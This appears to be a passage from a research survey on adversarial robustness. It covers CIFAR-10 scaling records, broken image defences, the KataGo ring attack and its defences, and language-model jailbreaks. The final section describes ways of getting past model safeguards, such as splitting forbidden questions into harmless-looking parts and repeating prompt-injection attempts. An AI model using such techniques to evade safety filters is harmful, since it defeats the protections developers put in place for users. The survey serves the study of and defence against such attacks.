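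Testing whether attacks transfer between models is most informative when the models were trained on separate data. The brittle-features explanation predicts strong transfer between such models, while explanations based on overfitting or a shortage of examples do not. Szegedy and colleagues found some transfer between ordinary networks whose training sets shared no pictures, which favours brittle features, at least for ordinary training. The evidence is more mixed after adversarial training. Many of the successful attacks that Crawford and colleagues examined hardly affected other networks, so the weaknesses they exploited look more like accidents of a training run.

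Training on mislabelled adversarial images helps to distinguish the brittle-features explanation from the one based on a shortage of examples. Ilyas and colleagues argue that in the Gaussian model, adversarial examples cannot serve as training examples of the opposite class unless the attacker is so strong that no robust classifier exists. Real networks did learn the true classes from such images, so a shortage of examples cannot be the whole explanation.

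Researchers can also check whether a repair covers attacks it was not designed for. In the story experiment, training on simpler attacks made the tool-assisted attack slower, so the repair gave some protection against a new attack. Snippets that fooled the final filter worked nearly as well against earlier versions, which suggests that most of the remaining failures were old ones that training had missed. If each training run had created its own failures, these snippets should have worked less well on the earlier filters. But the filters shared most of their training data, so this is weak evidence against overfitting.

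Alterations outside the perturbation set test the brittle-features prediction most directly. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that existing ImageNet defences had little robustness to new kinds of attack. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic deformations, which bend a picture slightly, sometimes made networks less robust to other alterations. Brittle features could explain this if the networks stopped using features that bending disrupts and relied more on others. A lack of capacity would predict this loss only if the network was too small to learn robustness to both kinds of alteration.

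A broader perturbation set should cover more brittle features. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes training against any change that is small according to a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look to people. The resulting model was more than twice as accurate as the next best model against a combination of five attacks, none of them used in training. This result fits the brittle-feature explanation, but it would also fit a geometric one if the broader training had changed the network's representation. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change the representation without training on a broader set, then test whether the network resisted the same five attacks.

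## How far data and computing power close the gap

If a shortage of examples causes the robust generalization gap, robust accuracy should keep rising as training sets grow. Since 2018, researchers have expanded CIFAR-10's training set from 50,000 images to hundreds of millions, nearly all synthetic, and have used larger networks and far more computing power. The best robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 has risen from about 47% to 73.7%.

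### The records

Schmidt and colleagues measured the 47% with a PGD attack. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, the network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.0%. The table shows the highest robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard for each of several years. The leaderboard starts with the AutoAttack result and lowers it if another attack reduces accuracy further.

| Year | Additional training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
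|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 500,000 real | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | real | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | real | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Networks trained only on the original 50,000 images have improved much less. The best of them on the leaderboard had 57.1% robust accuracy in 2020 and 58.1% in 2024.

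Under AutoAttack alone, the record would be 75.28%, set by a method introduced in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). After adversarial training, the method modifies the network so that values close to their training-set averages are replaced with those averages. The theory is that such small variations carry little information about the label but can be exploited by an attacker. However, the replacement also makes the gradient zero for those values, which removes information that gradient-based attacks use to choose a direction. An attack that substitutes a smooth approximation when it computes gradients cuts the score to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without the modification.

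No higher result has appeared on the leaderboard since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 73.71% network first, and Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. The RobustBench record on CIFAR-100 is 42.7%, set in 2023.

### Synthetic training images

Most of the additional images now come from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, a diffusion model produces a new picture that resembles its training data. If the model also receives a class name, the picture comes with a label. A model trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can therefore supply far more labeled examples than that, although every new picture depends on what the model learned from the originals.

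Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used 50 million such images to reach 70.7%. Two 2021 papers, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, had used 1 million and 100 million synthetic images. All three trained some of the same network designs, so their results on RobustBench allow a rough comparison:

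| Network | 1 million images (2021) | 100 million images (2021) | Better generator (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 (small) | 56.7% | 58.5% | – |
| WideResNet-28-10 (medium) | 60.7% | 63.4% | 67.3% (20 million images) |
| WideResNet-70-16 (large) | 64.2% | 66.1% | 70.7% (50 million images) |

Training on a hundred times as many images added only two or three points. The 2023 networks gained about four more points with fewer images. Their training methods also differed, so better images may not explain the whole gain.

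Synthetic data also make robust overfitting less likely. Rice and colleagues' networks trained on the same 50,000 images 200 times, which gave them many chances to memorize the hard ones. With hundreds of millions of images, a network can train on each one only once or twice. The first time, the image is effectively a test image, because the network can't have memorized it yet.

A network trained this way can still learn the generator's mistakes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that adding more images stopped helping sooner when the images were poor. With good generators, synthetic images can replace real ones completely. One of their networks, trained on 300 million synthetic images and no real ones, reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, above the previous record.

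### A formula for robust loss

Bartoldson and colleagues also produced the 73.71% record, using a scaling law to choose the size of the network and dataset. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from the resources used. Theirs predicts the loss on attacked test images from the number of weights $N$ and the number of training images $D$:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E .$$

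The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The constant $E$ remains even when both are unlimited. $B$ and $E$ also depend on image quality, which the researchers measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images. A perfect generator would have an FID of 0, and their best had 1.65.

They trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images from seven generators. For perfect images, the fitted values were $A = 6.69$, $B = 9.89$, $E = 0.48$, $\alpha = 0.24$ and $\beta = 0.23$. With exponents this small, halving the first term requires a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second requires about 20 times as many images.

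For a run as large as the record-setting one, with 366 million weights and 500 million training samples, the formula gives about 0.06 for the network term, 0.08 for the data term and 0.56 for the constant at the best generator's quality. More scaling can reduce only the first two terms, so it cannot bring the loss below 0.56 with that generator. The researchers' conversion from loss to accuracy puts this limit at about 84% robust accuracy. With perfect images the constant falls to 0.48, which gives their predicted ceiling of about 90%.

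Getting near that ceiling would take an enormous amount of computation. An adversarial training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, mostly because of the attack. The record run used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$, even with unlimited perfect data. 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time would need about 3,000 years to do that many. By their formula, the network would have a few trillion weights and train on tens of trillions of images.

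A test at moderate scale supported the formula. According to the formula, the previous record network was too large for its computing budget and was trained on too few images. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same budget, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one percentage point above the previous record.

The ceiling is much less certain, because $10^{30}$ operations is hundreds of millions of times more than the record run used. The estimate also depends on the type of curve. A second formula, which accounts for image quality differently, has a constant of 0.52, equivalent to a ceiling of about 87%. A third method fits a curve with no constant, and for one of the good generators it predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, which is below the 0.56 that the main formula gives as the minimum for that generator.

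### Attacked images that people misclassify

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record-setting network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions, then the originals, and rated their confidence. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

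Average human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, assuming people would correctly label the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. In one example, the attack made a horse look like a dog.

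These results challenge the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the correct label. Yang and colleagues had found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are much more than twice that far apart, but an attacker only needs to make a picture of a horse look like some dog, which need not be one in the dataset.

The study is small, and its raters knew the project. Some of their mistakes also had nothing to do with the attack. The raters labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, a reported 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals too. Those images account for roughly three or four of the ten points of human error.

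The close match between the human figure and the predicted ceiling may therefore be a coincidence. The ceiling is also for a network facing attacks designed against it, whereas the people saw attacks designed against one particular network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often, so human accuracy might fall further as networks improve.

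### Results on ImageNet and other tasks

Scaling has brought larger gains on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1 billion weights on more than 1 billion captioned web images. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 83.9% standard accuracy. The best earlier result in their comparison was 59.6%, and the highest AutoAttack score among the RobustBench models in Bunzel's comparison is 62.1%.

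To reduce the computation needed, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on shrunken images with a two-step attack, then finished with a short period on full-size images with a three-step attack. In their smaller runs, replacing ImageNet's 1.3 million images with a set of about 13 million, while keeping the network and the length of training the same, raised robust accuracy under PGD from 54.7% to 56.1%. Training longer on the larger set raised it to 58.3%. A bigger network was only 0.2 points better on the small dataset but 2.2 points better on the large one, so it needed more data to benefit much from its size.

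On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 52.5% in the smallest run to 68.2% in a run with 77 times as much computation, or about eight points for each tenfold increase, with no sign of levelling off. On CIFAR-10, the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts only one or two points per tenfold increase beyond the record run. The ImageNet result shows that the slow gains on CIFAR-10 are not a general rule. It does not refute the CIFAR-10 forecast, because the images and attack limit are different and the ImageNet networks started with less data relative to the difficulty of the task.

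The billion-weight network also did better against attacks it was not trained against. It was trained only against $\ell_\infty$ changes, yet its robust accuracy against $\ell_2$ changes of size 2 was 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network trained in the same way. The theorems about sample size do not predict this improvement, but a smoother network or better features could explain it.

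Certified robustness also depends on both data and network size. Prach and Lampert found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising as they added generated images to the original 50,000, but the gains eventually diminished if the network did not grow too. They cite another team's certified accuracy of 78.1%, achieved with a million generated images but for the much weaker $\ell_2$ limit of 36/255.

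For language models, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computation it takes to make spam classifiers of different sizes robust. The target was to cut the success rate of a gradient-guided text attack to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy. Larger models needed less computation to reach the target, relative to the computation used for their original training. But no model of any size reached it when training used a weaker attack that tries random words or word fragments.

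### More data without adversarial training

Ordinary models have also grown, and many now learn from billions of images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the models against colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the image, inserted objects, corruptions such as blur, and artistic renderings. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of images originally classified correctly that a model got wrong after the change.

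On average, the success rate was 3.2 points lower for models trained on ten times as much data and 13.4 points lower for models ten times as large. But larger models usually train on more data, so each figure partly reflects the other factor. In a joint fit of both factors, ten times as much data was associated with a drop of only 0.5 points, and ten times the model size with a drop of 12.5 points.

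Data quality seemed to matter more than quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% after training without labels on 142 million carefully selected images. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close but did not beat it. However, the 36 models also differ in design and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data selection.

None of these attacks searched for the worst change to a particular image, so the results are weak evidence about robust accuracy in the sense used for CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues' network had 0% robust accuracy after ordinary training on 500,000 additional images. More data can make an ordinarily trained model less sensitive to masks and blur without protecting it against PGD.

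Zimmerli and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on pictures covered by the masks. The networks learned to handle masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not masks of new colours, which fits the brittle-features explanation.

### How well each explanation fits

Results on CIFAR-10 strongly support the view that robust learning needs more examples. With the same large architecture, WideResNet-70-16, robust accuracy rose from 57.1% without additional images to 70.7% with 50 million synthetic ones. Better training methods contributed, but they have done little for networks trained only on the original images.

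The simplest mathematical version of that view fits the CIFAR-10 results less well. In the worked Gaussian example, going from one training example to ten raised robust accuracy from almost zero to 99.6%. CIFAR-10 shows no such jump, even with several thousand times more data. Its robust accuracy rises slowly, which looks more like Prach and Lampert's problems, where the number of examples needed grows extremely fast.

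Network size matters too. With 100 million synthetic images, the large network in the 2021 comparison was 7.6 points more robust than the small one, and under the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. But the large network reached 70.7% once it had better data, so it was already big enough to do so.

Overfitting explains little of the remaining gap. The network trained only on synthetic images had few chances to memorize any of them, yet it still misclassified 28% of test images under attack.

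Standard accuracy rose from 87.1% to 93.7% as robust accuracy improved, so developers did not have to trade one for the other over this range. A conflict between them could still contribute to a ceiling, as could brittle features or an unsuitable representation. Any of the three could leave errors that more data would not remove, so we can't tell them apart from the curves.

A flawed definition of the task explains some of the remaining error, but not most of it. Invalid images, which no longer show the right class clearly enough for people or GPT-4 to recognize it, account for 28% of the record network's mistakes under attack. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The other 1,902 mistakes are on images that people or GPT-4 can still classify correctly.

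## The record of attacks and defences

Every network that has held the CIFAR-10 record was adversarially trained. Researchers have also published many other kinds of defence, often with impressive robust accuracies, but stronger attacks have defeated many of them.

### Image defences that failed under stronger attacks

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the network's gradients useless to an attacker, for example by adding a processing step that has no gradient or by changing the input at random. The researchers worked around this and defeated six completely and one partly. The remaining two defences used adversarial training. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported attacks that defeated 13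 more defences. Their developers had tried to design attacks against their own systems, but those attacks were too weak.

These failures reflect poor evaluation rather than poor generalization. A network with obscured gradients can be just as vulnerable on its training images as on new ones, and a better attack exposes both weaknesses. The broken defences therefore don't help us choose between explanations of the robust generalization gap.

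Adversarially trained networks have withstood attacks much better within their perturbation sets. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by less than two percentage points from the figure they reported in 2017. To discourage developers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack, Croce and colleagues invite other researchers to submit attacks designed for particular models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The MeanSparse network lost its record after one such attack, but its score fell by only about two points.

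AutoAttack may still overstate robustness. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured how close it comes to the strongest available attacks. They ran a large pool of attacks, each of which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and kept the best result for each image. They then chose small groups of attacks that nearly matched the whole pool and tested them on 13 other defences. The groups came at least as close to the pool's result as AutoAttack did on 12 of these defences for $\ell_2$ changes and on up to 10 for $\ell_\infty$ changes.

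Ranking defences at a single perturbation size can mislead, because a network that is more robust than another at the customary limit can be less robust at a slightly larger one. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $\ell_2$ limit on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking. Because this comparison covers a range of perturbation sizes, it doesn't show how far the usual scores at 8/255 are too high.

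### Image alterations absent from training

In *OODRobustBench*, the largest study of new alterations, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 robust models. They first applied the attack used in training to images from other sources, or to images degraded by fog, blur, noise and similar effects. They then applied six attacks not used in training to the ordinary test images. For CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255, these were an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a limit of 12/255, an $\ell_2$ attack with a limit of 0.5, one that shifts colours, one that bends the picture, and two that can make any change a neural network rates as hard to notice.

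| CIFAR-10 training method | Robust accuracy, trained attack | Same attack, different or degraded images | Average over six untrained attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 unlabelled images | 59.8% | 36.7% | 31.1% |
| Adversarial training, 50 million synthetic images | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
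| Combination of two networks | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% |

From TRADES to the network trained with 50 million synthetic images, robust accuracy rose by 18.1 points against the attack used in training and by 9.3 points against others, so about half of the gain carried over. More data and larger networks helped against new attacks, but the newer networks lose more accuracy than earlier ones when the attack changes.

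Across the 706 models, robust accuracy under the trained attack predicted robust accuracy on different or degraded images quite well. It was a poor predictor for attacks such as bending and recolouring, which have no direct limit on pixel changes. Li and colleagues also looked for techniques that beat the general trend. More data, larger models and newer designs helped little or not at all, but a few adversarial training methods beat it. The clearest examples are in the last two rows of the table.

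Hypersphere embedding, which fixes the lengths of a network's features and weights, moved from 70th place under the trained attack to third overall. The scores alone don't show why. Such networks may rely on features that withstand more kinds of change. But rescaling a network's outputs can also make an attack fail for purely numerical reasons, and nobody has tested the six new attacks as thoroughly as the standard ones.

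Attacks that a network was not trained against also differ in strength. An attacker with a limit of 12/255 can do everything that one with a limit of 8/255 can do and more, so some loss of robust accuracy is unavoidable. Kang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing a network's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained against that attack. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with increasingly strong $\ell_\infty$ attacks and tested them on six other types of attack, including bending, artificial fog and artificial snow.

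| $\ell_\infty$ limit in training | Standard accuracy | Score, $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Mean score, six untrained attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Even very mild adversarial training more than doubled the network's score against attacks not used in training. Raising the limit beyond 4/255 continued to improve the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks for a while but lowered it against the others. Some of this decline comes from the loss of standard accuracy, because an image that a network misclassifies without an attack counts as an error under every attack. At the largest limit, the score against attacks not used in training was 31.8, but it would have been about 36 if it had fallen only in proportion to standard accuracy.

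Either brittle features or a lack of capacity could explain the additional loss. The experiment used only one network design, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

These alterations are all artificial. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) notes that, for networks trained from scratch, resistance to artificial blur and noise correlates only weakly with resistance to natural changes, such as photographs taken in different conditions. The scores are a better measure of how networks handle deliberate attacks than of how they handle photographs taken in bad weather.

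### The attack on KataGo

Go avoids several of the ambiguities in the image results. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures opposing stones by surrounding them. An attacker can make any legal move but no others, so every attack is within the permitted set. The rules also determine who has won, so there are no invalid examples. Robustness and ordinary strength do not conflict in principle, because a perfect player would win as often as possible and have no weaknesses to exploit.

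KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It picks moves by combining a neural network's output with a search through possible continuations, and more search makes it stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. It trained against increasingly strong versions of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.

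The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then wrote a rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against this patched version, they got an adversary with a different strategy, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo plays far better than any human, but the adversary won 97.3% of games against the original version and 95.7% against the patched one. At ten million steps per move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of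 its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until just before it lost the ring.

The adversary otherwise plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player that weak would normally win almost no games against either program. A Go expert on the team used the strategy far more successfully. After studying the adversary's games, the expert won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer.

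### Three defences for Go

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won hardly any games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, an adversary learned to beat the current program, and the program then played 18% of its training games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional network first combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain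 why KataGo misjudges large rings, whereas a transformer can compare distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer using only games it played against itself, and it won two of three games against professionals.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The last column of the table gives each adversary's training computation as a share of its opponent's. Both figures include computation inherited from earlier programs.

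| Defence | Adversary | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Added positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
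| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Newly trained adversaries beat every defence, although each program remained superhuman or nearly superhuman in ordinary play. After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of its games against the adversaries it had trained on, but a new adversary with no access to the intermediate versions still learned to beat it.

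The transformer's adversary used more than four times as much computation as the transformer itself, but most of that was training inherited from the original adversary. The additional training took about 410 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 chip), compared with 563 for the transformer. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 search steps, so the convolutional design is not the sole cause of the weakness.

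The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version took 3,671 GPU-days to train in total, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary, and it won less often. Fine-tuning an adversary against a defended KataGo also took more computation for each additional point of win rate. Wang and colleagues think that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo could require too much computation to be practical. This may be difficult to achieve because, over the nine rounds, finding the attacks to train against took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them.

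KataGo also lost some ordinary playing strength as it became more robust. With equal search, the undefended KataGo of 2022 won 66% of its games against the program that had gone through the nine rounds of training. A perfect player would be both strong and robust, so this loss must come from the training.

A weak attack can easily make a defence look stronger than it is. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096, even after further training. Judged by that adversary alone, the program would look almost secure at 4,096 steps, where the last adversary of the series won 59% of games.

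Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers in a later defence, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 recorded games of the original ring attack, what they call attack probability was 70.4% for a purely convolutional network and 23.9% for the mixed one. The mixed network also estimated the state of rings more accurately. The same caution applies here, because the attacker in a recorded game cannot adapt to a new opponent, and KataGo's first defence had also looked excellent against the original adversary.

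### Why the ring attack keeps returning

Nearly all the reliable adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained used some version of the ring attack. The versions differed in the size and shape of the ring, and most of all in the stones inside it. An amateur can defend against all of them in much the same way, but the defended programs seem to have learned each one more or less separately. The only reliable attack of another kind was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

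A shortage of suitable examples would explain much of this. Large rings rarely arise when a strong program plays itself, yet they can take an enormous number of forms. If learning one form helps little with the next, a few thousand examples won't be enough. The problem of Prach and Lampert is the extreme case, because the label of one combination of signs gives no information about the others. In Go, though, people learn a general rule for rings from a few games, so the data contain a simple pattern that the networks fail to learn.

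The Go results also broadly fit the brittle-features explanation. KataGo's learned way of judging whether a group of stones is safe works in ordinary games but fails on rings. If the explanation is right, separately trained programs should share such a weakness, and KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the transformer all do, so it is probably not an accident of one training run. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since playing only against copies of itself does little to lead a program into positions that both sides misjudge.

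An unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness cannot explain why Go programs are vulnerable. The programs are already superhuman, so high average skill doesn't guarantee robustness. Network size is harder to rule out as a cause, because Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer would judge rings of stones correctly.

### Language models

Attackers of language models have far more freedom than attackers of image classifiers. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. The user can write anything, at any length, over any number of turns. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this freedom makes robustness harder to define, achieve and measure than it was for images, where researchers have still not achieved it after a decade of work.

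Without a defined perturbation set, we can't tell whether an attack succeeded by searching more thoroughly or by using a new kind of alteration. For a CIFAR-10 network, we can check whether any pixel changed by more than 8/255. Language has no comparable test. If a model trained to refuse a harmful request answers a reworded version, we can't tell whether its training missed a case it was supposed to cover or the attacker went beyond what the training covered. We therefore can't use the record of jailbreaks to decide between explanations that make different predictions about these two kinds of failure.

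The strength of the attack is also uncertain. Gradients are much less useful for choosing words than for changing pixels, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Automated attacks often produce gibberish, and people still find better attacks than programs do. A low success rate may mean only that the testers were not skilled or patient enough. Developers who train a model against known attacks also have no equivalent of PGD to generate strong new ones automatically.

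Scoring errors can make a model look more or less robust than it is. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when it is useless to the attacker, which understates the model's robustness. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the two will tend to overlook the same harmful answers, and the defence will look better than it is. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a team repeating an experiment may unknowingly test a different system.

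Narrower tasks allow more controlled experiments, and the results resemble those for images. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, adversarial training made a story filter's failures take longer to find but did not eliminate them. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, spam classifiers reached their robustness target only when training used a strong attack.

Newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones, and Rando and colleagues accept that this may be real progress. But they argue that the improvement may mostly concern typical attacks, while a determined attacker can still get harmful answers from most models. The prompt-injection tests of Claude Opus 4.5 show how much persistence can matter, since a single attempt rarely succeeded but a series of 100 usually did.

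Preventing jailbreaks may also be easier than classifying images robustly, because some answers can be forbidden in every context. A developer may want a language model never to give instructions for building a bomb, whereas an image classifier has to give the label "guacamole" to pictures of guacamole but not to pictures of cats, however an attacker alters them. Researchers have looked for internal signals that a model is about to give a forbidden answer, but attackers have found ways around some of these methods. An attacker can also split a forbidden question into several harmless-looking ones.

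Companies increasingly surround a model with filters and other safeguards, so that an attack has to get past all of them. If 10% of attempts get past the model and 10% get past a separate filter, only 1% succeed when the two fail independently, but 10% succeed when the same attempts defeat both. The brittle-features explanation gives some reason to expect shared failures when the model and the filter learned from similar data. Rando and colleagues agree that layered defences have protected users, but warn that the added complexity and secrecy make it harder for outsiders to find out how well the system would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

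For scientific purposes, they recommend smaller problems with precise rules. Researchers could, for example, limit an attacker to adding a fixed number of words before a request. This limit would exclude most real attacks, as the 8/255 limit does for images. But it would define a perturbation set for language models, so researchers could measure the models' robust generalization gap as they do on CIFAR-10.
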